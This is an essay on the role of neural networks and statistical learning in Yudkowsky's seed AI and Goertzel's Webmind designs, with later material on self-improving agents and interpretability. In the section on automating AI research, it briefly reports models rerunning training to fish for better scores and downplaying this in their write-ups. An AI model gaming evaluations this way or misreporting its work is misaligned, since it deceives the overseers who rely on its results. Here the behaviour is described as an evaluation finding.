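# Neural networks and statistical learning in the general AI designs of 1998 to 2002

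## The designs, their authors and the methods in dispute

Between 1998 and 2002, when most AI programs did a single job such as playing chess or sorting documents, a few people outside mainstream AI research published designs for a complete artificial mind, a program that could learn to handle problems of any kind. The two best-known designs are seed AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky began to describe at eighteen, and the Webmind AI Engine, which Ben Goertzel and the staff of a New York start-up built between 1997 and 2001. Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about a good deal, but both denied that a mind could consist of a trained neural network or any other model fitted to data. Both still found uses for such models.

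The two men ruled out different things for different reasons. The most capable AI programs of 2026 are very large trained networks, but that may not mean both men were simply wrong, because a reason can be sound even where the forecast that went with it failed.

### The seed AI texts

Seed AI is Yudkowsky's term for a program that can understand and rewrite its own source code, and so make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998) put the first long description of one, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on the web on 7 September 1998. He described it as "a fairly massive tome", about half finished at 210 kilobytes, and released it early for the Singularity Colloquium, an online debate about what would follow the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The contents list includes a section on "Grounding (vs. symbols and stochastics)", so he was already opposing both symbolic and statistical methods,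 at least in a heading. Other sections cover modules for particular domains, a world-model that integrates them, memory, and "self-swallowing compilers".

Max More, a philosopher in the same debate, was sure that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would lead at once to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered that a self-improving program would most likely stall at the point where it had to understand its own architecture. Once past that point, he thought, it could design new abilities for itself and would quickly pass human intelligence. He called the page a series of educated guesses and conceded more than once that More could be right.

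In May 2000 Yudkowsky released a rewrite, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky 2000), with 180 kilobytes of finished sections, and told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". In July he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates a further version, 2.2.0, to 7 September 2000. The May rewrite changed his strategy as well as his theory. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) had proposed an open-source project feeding a whole AI industry, with a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. In a note added after July 2000, he declared much of that plan obsolete because a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team do the job with fewer resources.

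The institute released the successor document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on 18 May 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the most academic of the series, is a long paper that divides a mind into five levels of organization: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky announced it on 21 April 2002 and described it as a draft chapter for a forthcoming book, *Real AI*, which appeared years later under a different title.

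### Webmind Inc. and its manuscript

Goertzel developed Webmind at a company with paid staff. According to *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript he finished in the spring of 2001 with major contributions from the AI researcher Pei Wang, the firm incorporated in August 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation, and by March 2001 its AI division had roughly 45 people, about 30 of them in Brazil. They were building a large network of typed nodes and links, with added modules for reasoning, language, categorization and other functions. Goertzel predicted a program capable of highly intelligent English conversation within one to three years, and a version able to modify its own source code one to three years after that. The plan for Webmind thus included self-modification, as the plan for seed AI did, but at a later stage. By April 2001 the company was filing for bankruptcy, and several dozen of the AI staff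 carried on without pay.

The theory behind the engine was older than the company. Goertzel called it the psynet model, which describes a mind as a self-organizing network of actors that recognize and create patterns in one another. He described the model as a conceptual framework compatible with a vast number of possible AI systems. He conceded that experience with the software had shown the model to be insufficient as a recipe for a thinking machine, which is why the engine has the modules.

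### Who read them, and what remains

Almost none of this appeared in AI journals or at AI conferences. Yudkowsky announced his drafts on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who expected technology to transform the human condition. He also reached readers of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization in Palo Alto, with a notice titled *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*. It gave a short definition of seed AI as a program that can understand and rewrite its own source code. From 2001 much of the discussion took place on another mailing list, SL4. In June 2001 Goertzel posted *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel 2001) there, circulating the business plan for a new company that would combine "statistical and machine learning techniques" with what he called artificial cognition technology.

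The early reception was enthusiastic, but it did not come from experts. Four days after the first announcement, the writer Damien Broderick said he was awe-struck. Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, was still "eagerly awaiting some detailed commentary from the computing gurus", and complained that the author seemed to know little of the last forty or fifty years of philosophy. Some readers saw the text as something to build from. In the spring of 2001, in the thread *Making HAL Your Pal*, Brian Atkins quoted a list member who recommended *Coding a Transhuman AI* as a blueprint and urged keen programmers to pick one module and start.

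The two projects came together in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), a Springer collection of papers on what its editors defined as the explicit pursuit of general intelligence in the short term. Cassio Pennachin had managed Webmind's AI division, and Wang, who contributed a chapter, had been its first paid employee. In an online introduction also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) writes that compilation began in 2001 and that the book was published in 2006, although the copyright page says 2007. Wang traces the field of artificial general intelligence to this book. He adds that mainstream AI did not widely accept the field's outlook, so its researchers set up their own conferences from 2008 and a journal in 2009.

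*Levels of Organization*, *Singularity Analysis* and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky's companion work on how to make such a program benevolent, are available complete. The opening chapters of *Digital Intuition* are public, but Goertzel restricted the rest to selected readers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. *Coding a Transhuman AI* and *General Intelligence and Seed AI* are known only from contents lists, Yudkowsky's posts about them, and passages that he or his readers quoted. One such passage, in a 1999 exchange headed *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, describes the layers of processing in vision as "not chaotic" and "not stochastic", a series of ordered steps that use a great deal of computer code to extract higher and higher features. Such fragments are good evidence of what Yudkowsky held in those years but poor evidence of what he left out, so the 2002 paper is a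 safer guide to his considered position on neural networks.

### Symbols and networks

A week after the first announcement, a list member, Emmanuel Charpentier, argued to Yudkowsky in favor of neural networks. He said the networks of the day were very simple but effective at some tasks, so memory, analogy, imagination and intuition could be expected to emerge from better ones. In his reply, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) defined two schools and rejected both.

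The first method is classical AI, which most people call symbolic AI. A symbolic program uses explicit rules to manipulate explicit tokens that stand for concepts. Given the tokens "raven" and "bird" and the statements that every raven is a bird and that Edgar is a raven, it derives that Edgar is a bird. A programmer can read each step, but the program can use only what someone has written down and what follows from it.

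Connectionism, the second school, is the view that thinking is best explained or built as the activity of neural networks. Yudkowsky defined it more harshly, as the idea that nobody can explicitly program intelligence and that "it has to be caught in a neural net". That definition is loaded, since people who build networks explicitly program a good deal, including the arrangement of the units and the rule for changing the weights, and leave the content to training. Yudkowsky called both schools "flat wrong" and insisted that thought has to be programmed by hand, with lots of hard work.

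A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and the arithmetic of a single unit fits on one line. Take a unit with three inputs of 1, 0 and 1, connection weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and a constant term, the bias, of −0.5. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up:

(0.6 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.4

The unit then passes the sum *s* through a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A common choice is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which here gives about 0.60. This output may serve as an input to other units. A network can contain a handful of units or many billions. What the network computes depends on its weights, which nobody can choose by hand unless the network is very small.

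Backpropagation is the usual way to find the weights. If the correct output in the example was 1, the error is about 0.40, and calculus shows how much a small change in each weight would reduce it. For this unit, the correction is the error times the slope of the squeezing function (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24) times the input on that connection. With a step size of 1, the bias and the two weights whose input was 1 each rise by about 0.096. The weight whose input was 0 does not change, because it did not affect the output. With these changes, the unit's output rises to about 0.67. In a network with several layers, the units in the middle have no correct output to compare with, so the procedure works backwards from the end. Each middle unit receives a share of the later units' corrections, in proportion to the weights that connect it to them, and scales that share by its own slope. Training repeats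 this over many examples, often millions of times.

Hebbian learning is simpler than backpropagation and needs no correct answers to learn from. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In a program, the change in weight is the step size multiplied by the activities of the two units. If the activities are 1 and 0.6 and the step size is 0.1, the weight grows by 0.06. Links between items that often occur together become strong, so the rule suits networks of associations. The main difference from backpropagation is that Hebbian learning does not measure whether the network is getting better at any task.

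### Learning from data without a network

Both of those procedures adjust weights in a network. Statistical learning is a wider category that includes any method of fitting a model to data so that it predicts new cases well, whether or not the model is a neural network. Researchers choose a family of possible models, a measure of error, and a method for finding a model in that family with a small average error on the examples. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points is the oldest case. A flexible enough model can match its examples perfectly, noise included, and then fail on anything new, so researchers keep back some data and test on that. A network trained by backpropagation is one kind of statistical learner, and a program that sorts documents by counting words is another. In 1999 Webmind's staff were already sorting texts from financial message boards.

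Bayes' theorem answers a narrower question, namely how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H once E is known. Suppose that 1 in 100 messages on a financial board concerns a takeover, that the word "bid" occurs in 60% of those, and that it occurs in 3% of all the others. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 concern a takeover and 60 of them contain the word. Of the remaining 9,900, another 297 contain it. A message with "bid" in it therefore has a 60 in 357 chance, about 17%, of concerning a takeover. The word has raised the probability seventeenfold and the hypothesis is still probably false. The theorem is a rule of probability, and by itself it learns nothing. It becomes part of a learning method when the percentages come from counts in data and the program updates them as more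 data arrives.

### Core, component and tool

A method can be the core of a mind, a component of it or a tool it uses, so asking only whether the two designs accepted or rejected these methods is too coarse. If a method is the core, thinking consists of it, and the rest of the program exists only to feed it and act on its output. A component is one working part among others, and a tool is something the mind uses as a person uses a calculator. A part can be indispensable without being the core. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the example of the heart, which people cannot function without but which does not explain how they hunt.

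The calculator comparison is also Yudkowsky's, from the reply to Charpentier, where he applied it to symbolic methods. His program would use classical algorithms for arithmetic or chess in the way that "Emmanuel uses a pocket calculator". Four years later, in the 2002 paper, he gave neural networks a slightly different role. He grouped them with search trees and evolutionary computation as standalone methods that might be "useful tools for shoring up the initial stages" of a general AI. This is closer to a temporary component than to a calculator, because the programmers would use the network to support a part of the mind that does not yet work. The one exception to this tolerance was semantic networks, which represent knowledge as labelled nodes and links, and which he considered "poisonous to AI research". The two editors of the volume that included the paper had spent years building a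 semantic network.

Seed AI was still supposed to learn. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a post of August 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted programmers first to write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand and get it working inside a thought planned in advance. They would then delete the concept and see whether the program could form it again, at first with help and later in a model world where the concept would obviously be useful. The program would learn using machinery that people had designed for the purpose, and only after they had seen the finished concept work. Training a neural network instead starts with examples, and the resulting concept has to be looked for in the weights, where it may not be possible to find.

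Goertzel gave learning from data a larger role. Webmind had modules for evolutionary learning, categorization and finding trends in numbers, and its nodes passed activation to one another in a way Goertzel called neural-network-like. His team also tried to have the engine learn language from text without supervision, but this did not work well enough. They turned to grammatical rules learned from annotated sentences, which they regarded as a partial solution, and then settled on a "Baby Webmind" that would learn words by interacting with people in a simple simulated world. Learning was essential to this design, but it was spread over many mechanisms, and Goertzel did not consider any of them to be the mind.

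The question is therefore what role each design gave to learning from data, and why. The requirement that a program understand its own code explains much of the role learning had in seed AI. Webmind's planners could put off that requirement to a later version.

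## Self-modification and the objection that trained networks cannot be read

Readers on the Extropians list questioned Yudkowsky about *Coding a Transhuman AI* in the week after its release, and he gave his plainest reason for keeping neural networks out of the core in his replies. He had remarked that designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Joe Jenkins, a list member, asked whether designing a mind meant breeding one with genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection, and why the result would be any easier to untangle. On 10 September 1998 Yudkowsky answered that it would not be any easier, and that his text therefore recommended neural networks only as "a last resort". He said that someone had to think until he understood what the brain does and how, and then deliberately program it.

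Jenkins had asked about evolution, but the answer was about networks. In both cases an automatic search finds the structure, so nobody needs to know why it works. Jenkins also asked why anyone would have to untangle a whole mind and not just its interfaces. The reply was that people who untangled only the interfaces could add only "surface links to pocket calculators" and never make basic improvements.

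Four days later he insisted that classical AI and connectionism were "flat wrong" and that thought must be programmed by hand. This is compatible with "a last resort", though it sounds more absolute, because he was rejecting two theories of what thinking consists of. His earlier statement was advice on building, and it allowed a trained network where nobody knew how to write the code.

Emmanuel Charpentier, who had argued for networks, pointed out that the brain is full of neurons. Yudkowsky answered on 11 September that a brain need not be based on neurons any more than a spreadsheet is based on silicon atoms, since neurons may only supply processing power for programs that work on other principles. He doubted that association, which small artificial networks do well, was the foundation of thought. This seems right as a reply to Charpentier, but if a network can run any program, training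 might find the right one without anyone having written it. Yudkowsky denied that this would happen. He wrote that memory, abstract thought and reflexive reasoning "will not emerge spontaneously" and that programmers would have to put them in. This was an empirical prediction, which he later supported with a general argument against single learning principles.

### Domain modules and the pocket calculator

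Instead of a network, he proposed a set of domain modules, or "domdules", each with hand-written code for one kind of problem. His model for analogy was Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's program for solving letter-string puzzles.

Matt Gingell, another list member, objected in September 1999 that modules of specialized knowledge around a central world-model were just classical AI again. Yudkowsky replied that the modules held codelets (small pieces of working code) rather than facts, and that they covered domains like causality, similarity and reflexivity rather than the French Revolution or cars. He added that there was no central world-model, since the term was only a way of viewing the contents of all the modules together. This answers the charge about facts, but seed AI still shared a weakness with symbolic programs, because people had to think of every basic ability and write it down.

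Yudkowsky conceded that modules alone would not make a mind. A program that recognizes printed characters and a program for technical drawing would remain separate unless some symbols applied in both and a single mental image could have parts in both. He estimated that 80% of the challenge lay in the core architecture that would bind the modules together.

The module that mattered most for self-improvement was the one for program code. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) compared it to the visual cortex and intended the analogy to be exact. A person reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line and infers higher structures, such as conditionals and search trees. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of which lines serve which purposes. An AI with a codic cortex would see all of the code and its higher features at once, up to the limits of its working memory.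 A missing null-pointer check would stand out as an edge does to the eye. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to achieve this perception was to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, forming a "stochastic, distributed image" of what the line does. The codic cortex would only see or visualize code, while higher levels of the AI would understand its purpose and design new code.

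The calculator comparison concerned the opposite end of the design. Yudkowsky wanted a fallible high level that could cope with inconsistent and incomplete information and consciously direct very fast low-level algorithms. He called those algorithms "downright stupid", but they could not make high-level mistakes because they had no high level. People cannot direct their own neurons this way, so they have to multiply two twenty-digit numbers with their whole brain and a pencil, and even then they get a digit or two wrong. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with the chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, then lose awareness for a fraction of a second while the machine went through a million moves.

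### From self-improvement to the exclusion of networks

Gingell had also remarked that anyone who writes a program able to improve itself in an open-ended way has already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the whole problem of seed AI. Combined with the remark about untangling, that requirement gives an argument against a trained core:

1. A seed AI becomes more intelligent by understanding its own code and rewriting it.
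2. What a trained network knows sits in its weights, where neither people nor the network can read it.
3. So a trained network cannot be the core of a seed AI.

An earlier revision of *Seed AI*, an entry in LessWrong's community wiki, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend: neural networks "may have a much harder time" improving themselves. Even the strong version excludes networks only from seed AI, not from intelligence in general, since human brains are intelligent even though they are hard to read and do not rewrite themselves. Ruling out a trained core for any powerful AI also requires assuming that an AI will become powerful by rewriting its own code.

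Yudkowsky did believe that, because of a feedback loop. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky related computing power, the efficiency with which a program uses it, and the intelligence that results. More intelligence lets the program optimize its code, which raises efficiency and so raises intelligence again. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that every gain makes possible a further gain *r* times as large. After a first gain of 1, the total is

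1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 and the program stalls. If *r* is 1.2, the tenth gain is already more than five times the first, and growth continues until something such as the hardware limits it. He had predicted a stall to Max More. It would happen because a program that did not understand its own architecture could "only optimize optimizers". His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program itself new domains. He attached "no great force" to his guess that this was the last barrier.

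By July 1999 Yudkowsky had a further reason to want separate, readable parts. He argued that improving a program involves subproblems that call for different kinds of thinking, such as causal analysis and combinatorial design. The program could measure how much each module contributes to success on each subproblem, then use all its abilities together to improve one module at a time. This would avoid the dead end of a single ability trying to optimize itself.

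Backpropagation assigns that kind of credit weight by weight, so training already improves a network in detail without anyone needing to know what any weight means. On the SL4 list, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, by which he meant learning, from strong self-improvement. In his examples of the weak kind, a powerful outside process made the improvements without becoming more powerful itself. Backpropagation fits that description, since the rule for changing the weights stays the same however good the network becomes. The open question is whether a trained network can improve the process that trains it.

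### Improving a system without reading its weights

Between 1998 and 2026, researchers made neural networks vastly more capable while understanding very little of what the weights encode. They changed the data, the arrangement of the units, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting weights, then trained a new network and tested it. The training code is short and readable compared with the resulting network. An AI doing the same job would need to understand how networks are trained, which is much easier than understanding several billion weights.

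The method's drawback is that the researcher often cannot predict whether a change will help and has to run an experiment to find out. In 1998 computing power was too scarce to run many such experiments, so a program that understood its own workings would have had a large advantage. That advantage shrinks as experiments become easier to run.

The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits its own code, so it comes close to seed AI in form. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

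Their system starts with one agent, a language model with some Python code that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs from its own tests, proposes a feature, and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one several generations later.

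After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own work. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version of the system in which a fixed agent made all the modifications, and another that had no archive and could build only on the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system, so self-modification and the archive each contributed to the improvement.

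The system did improve by reading and rewriting code, as Yudkowsky had said a seed AI would. But its ability to read code came from a trained network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a programmed codic cortex. Evidently a network can be good at reading programs even though its own weights are unreadable. The 1998 argument did not allow for a system that uses an opaque network to modify its readable code.

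The experiment is a weaker counterexample than it may appear, because the language model stayed frozen throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Better tools around an unchanged model are close to the "surface links" that Yudkowsky had dismissed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out because of the computing it would require. Some later systems can modify more of their own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for self-modification editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. The survey describes these as changes to the scaffolding, the code around a model.

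To change the core itself, an AI would have to find better ways of training networks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method of post-training (the stage that refines a model after its main training) that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. For comparison, the group used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

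Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods Sol had access to. It also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared runs of similar duration and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, although their working notes showed they knew this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still did not fully solve the task.

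These failures give the legibility argument little support. Owen and Bye attribute them to a lack of good ideas and to difficulty in carrying ideas out, and the newer models struggled with the execution even when they knew the answer. Nothing in their account suggests that the models would have succeeded if they had been able to read their own weights. The test does show that in October 2026 a strong model could not be left alone to do this kind of research, but it covered only one task and used one human method as the standard.

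Other measurements show faster progress on narrower tasks. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents post-train other models, scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in roughly six months, according to figures quoted by Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*. Speedruns, where the goal is to reach a fixed level of performance with as little training as possible, test whether agents can find new techniques. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* credits Claude Fable with real innovations in a speedrun on a small image-recognition task. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had mostly shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a language-model speedrun that initially took 3,290 steps, against a human record claim of 2,600. The winning changes were to the optimizer,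 the rule that turns errors into new weights. An agent can therefore work on the learning rule itself, which stays fixed in weak self-improvement.

If such work were already speeding itself up, with *r* well above 1, records for algorithmic efficiency should eventually fall at an increasing rate. The evaluation group METR looked for this in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), using the histories of seven problems, including image recognition, data compression, chess and matrix multiplication. Language models had contributed to two of the series, but none of the seven showed a clear change of slope comparable to those in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

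On this evidence, the first step of the argument is too narrow, because a system can improve itself or a successor without reading any weights. Nobody has yet shown a system that does so without human help for long enough to complete Yudkowsky's loop.

### What researchers can read in a network

Every weight in a trained network can be inspected, and anyone with enough patience could work through the arithmetic. If there are only three weights, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, it is easy to see that the first input counts most and the second counts against. But in a network with billions of weights, inspecting them individually reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned, because a single piece of knowledge may involve very many weights and a single unit may take part in many unrelated pieces of knowledge.

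Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, has made the second step less absolute. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a way of tracing some of the steps between a question and an answer in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable network, whose units each tend to respond to one recognizable thing, to stand in for parts of the original. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity representing Texas that led to activity representing Austin. To check that the model actually used this route, they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

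The researchers could read part of what the network did, which is more than Yudkowsky's remark about untangling would suggest. But they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. Their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Explaining one answer is also far from understanding a network well enough to redesign it, which a seed AI would need to do.

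People can also read the reasoning that current models write out in words before they answer. Epoch AI caught the inflated results by reading Fable 5's reasoning, which described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye also inferred from the behavior of another model, GPT-6 Astra, that it already knew of SDPO, partly because it had searched the code it was given for that name. Written reasoning is not a full substitute for reading the network. When the Anthropic researchers had Claude add 36 and 59, they found one internal path estimating the size of the sum and another working out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as in school arithmetic.

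Hand-written code is less readable than the argument assumes. Yudkowsky said in 2000 that people lose track of any program that is not very small, and he proposed the codic cortex as the remedy. His idea of running each line on many inputs and recording what it does would also work on the units of a network, and interpretability researchers do something similar. Programs are still much easier to read than networks, because a programmer usually leaves names, comments and a division into parts that correspond to purposes, while training does not reward a network for having any of these. This is a difference of degree, and better tools can reduce it.

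### From an engineering objection to a safety objection

Yudkowsky's view of how readable networks are changed. In a 2008 blog post on logical and connectionist AI, he described a neural network without hostility, as a system with continuous parameters that climbs a slope towards better performance. He granted that backpropagation works well on a wide class of problems. He also called a network more analyzable than a typical logical program, because more of the real work happens on the chip, where it can be inspected, and less in the heads of the people who type in the tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the reason he had given Jenkins ten years earlier.

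In 2008 he complained that advocates of neural networks had divided AI into two camps and wrongly counted every failure of logic-based AI as evidence for their own. Networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, he noted, and he drew no conclusion from that either. He also mentioned a running robot whose control network had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and whose builders knew exactly how it worked. Such a network can be as easy to read as any other program. He remained sure that old-style symbolic AI would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. A forum writer later said that he still preferred symbolic AI around 2015, but has since called that memory unreliable.

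In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and called them "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers". He guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which is about trained networks throughout, he and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that companies grow such systems rather than craft them, so nobody can choose or check what goals the systems will end up with.

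The objection later changed, although it still rested on the fact that trained networks cannot be read. In 1998 this opacity was supposed to stop a network from becoming very intelligent, because neither the network nor its makers could improve what they did not understand. In 2023 and 2025 the networks become very intelligent anyway, and the objection is that their makers cannot tell whether they are safe.

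Some of his defenders say that safety was his main concern about networks all along, and that he was wrong only about how soon they would work, as nearly everyone was in 2008. Their account is plausible for 2008. In a book chapter on AI risk that year, he retold the story of a network that the army trained to spot camouflaged tanks but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story may be apocryphal, as he noted, but it illustrates a safety problem, because the network passed its tests for a reason nobody had intended. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that the analogy does not hold for reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in general.

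The defense is weaker for 1998. The reason Yudkowsky gave Jenkins was that people should be able to make basic improvements, which had nothing to do with safety. In November 1999, when a list member raised the fear that seed AI would turn on humanity, he answered that he was "certainly" not worrying about it becoming a nemesis. The engineering objection came first, and the forecast it contained turned out to be wrong.

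Critics such as Clara Collier see a more general problem. Reviewing the 2025 book in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind hand-coded systems, each with its own architecture. Collier wrote that the architecture, the training methods and the requirements for progress have all changed since then, yet Yudkowsky and Soares still reach the same conclusions. Collier suggested that the change might matter because today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

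An employee of the institute, who did not claim to represent Yudkowsky, replied that the case for concern depended on how powerful a system is and how precisely anyone can specify its goals. It had never depended on the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), about which Yudkowsky had made some wrong guesses. The employee compared this to watching a strong chess program play, when a spectator may guess the moves wrong and still be confident about who will win. The employee also argued that if a machine whose parts people understand would be hard to make safe, one that nobody understands should be harder. The critics answered that nobody can show in advance that every imaginable kind of AI is deadly, so near-certainty about extinction has to rest on facts about how the actual systems work.

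The employee's reply answers the charge of inconsistency, since someone who thought a legible mind would be dangerous has no reason to worry less about an illegible one. It does less to answer Collier's point about human writing. The builder of a hand-coded mind would have to specify its values from nothing, while a network trained on human text already has a great deal of information about what people value. The network may still not act on that information, and nobody can yet tell by reading the weights whether it will.

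## Complexity of mind and the objection to a single learning principle

The argument about unreadable weights applies only to an AI that has to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky made a broader argument in Part I of the 2002 paper, which would rule out a trained core even for an AI that never modified its own code. He argued that a mind has too many different working parts for any single method to produce it. Backpropagation, logical deduction and evolutionary search are each a single method, so the argument covers most of what AI researchers had tried by then.

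### A system of specialized parts

Yudkowsky begins with the human brain, where anatomists divide the cortex into 52 areas on each side. He calls intelligence a supersystem, a system made of interdependent systems. Some parts serve a particular skill, while others do internal jobs such as storing memories. A mind that lost one of these internal parts would stop working rather than become slightly less clever.

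The next premise concerns how the parts arose. Natural selection has no foresight, so a new part spreads only if it is useful straight away, alongside the parts the species already has. Suppose that an eye needed separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each gene occurred independently in 20% of a population. The chance that one animal had all five would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125

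If the genes for an eye were each uncommon, complete eyes would be so rare that selection could hardly favor them. The genes for a complex organ therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and each new part builds on parts that almost every member has. Yudkowsky inferred that AI researchers should worry less about what makes one person smarter than another, and more about the vast machinery that all people share and an amoeba lacks.

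Natural selection keeps whatever helps, even if it makes the whole more complicated. It does not favor minds that run on one simple principle, and Yudkowsky attributed AI's earlier failures to the search for such a principle.

He did not want programmers to copy the brain. Evolution reached general intelligence only after accumulating much machinery for other purposes. A designer can plan for general intelligence from the start, and can add several parts at once even if none is useful alone. He expected a successful AI to begin as a complete but "imbecilic" mind that would then help build itself. Even this first version would need many parts in the right arrangement. He did not offer complexity as the secret of intelligence, though, and he considered complexity for its own sake worse than useless.

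### Physics envy

Yudkowsky uses the term "physics envy" for the hope that one simple underlying process will explain everything about intelligence. Physicists can reasonably look for a deeper layer that follows a few equations. AI researchers already know their bottom layer, ones and zeroes, and have to work out what to build from it, just as someone who knows that a bicycle is made of atoms still has to work out where to put them. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about early enthusiasm for neural networks, whose promoters had boasted that they shared the parallel architecture of the human brain. An earthworm's brain is also parallel, so parallelism alone does not explain human intelligence.

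Yudkowsky had been making this complaint for at least a year. In April 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a reader of Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI*, asked him where he stood in the old dispute over whether thinking consists of manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky replied that he had grown up with that dispute and found it sloppy. He was annoyed by what he called the Physicist's Paradigm, the idea that one major trick has to be the whole answer, and almost as annoyed by the opposite idea, that a collection of little tricks would be enough. He thought a mind takes "lots and lots of major tricks", and that nobody who has found several can be sure of having found them all.

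In the same message, he wrote that people attribute an enormous amount of function to the small piece of the mind they happen to know about, whether that piece is a symbol in a program or a Hopfield network (a neural network that restores a stored pattern from a fragment of it). The charge of physics envy therefore applied to symbols and networks alike. A network could have a place in the design as long as nobody expected the rest of the mind to follow from it.

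Yudkowsky suggested that AI researchers kept returning to these methods because a programmer can get a neural network, a search tree or a genetic algorithm working without building anything else first. He thought EURISKO, Lenat's self-revising program, contained ideas that were at least as general, but almost nobody reused them. He guessed that this was because the source code was not open and the design was far too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. If he was right, the popularity of standalone methods is weak evidence of their merit as theories of mind.

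### Genericity and generality

The most specific charge against neural networks is that they are generic without being general. In 2002, a programmer could use the same training procedure to produce one network that read handwritten digits and another that flagged suspicious bank transactions. The procedure was generic because it worked on many problems. Neither network was general, since the digit reader could not assess bank transactions or learn to do so on its own. Yudkowsky wrote, "Genericity is not the same as generality." He accepted such methods as temporary support for an early AI, but not as substitutes for a complete one.

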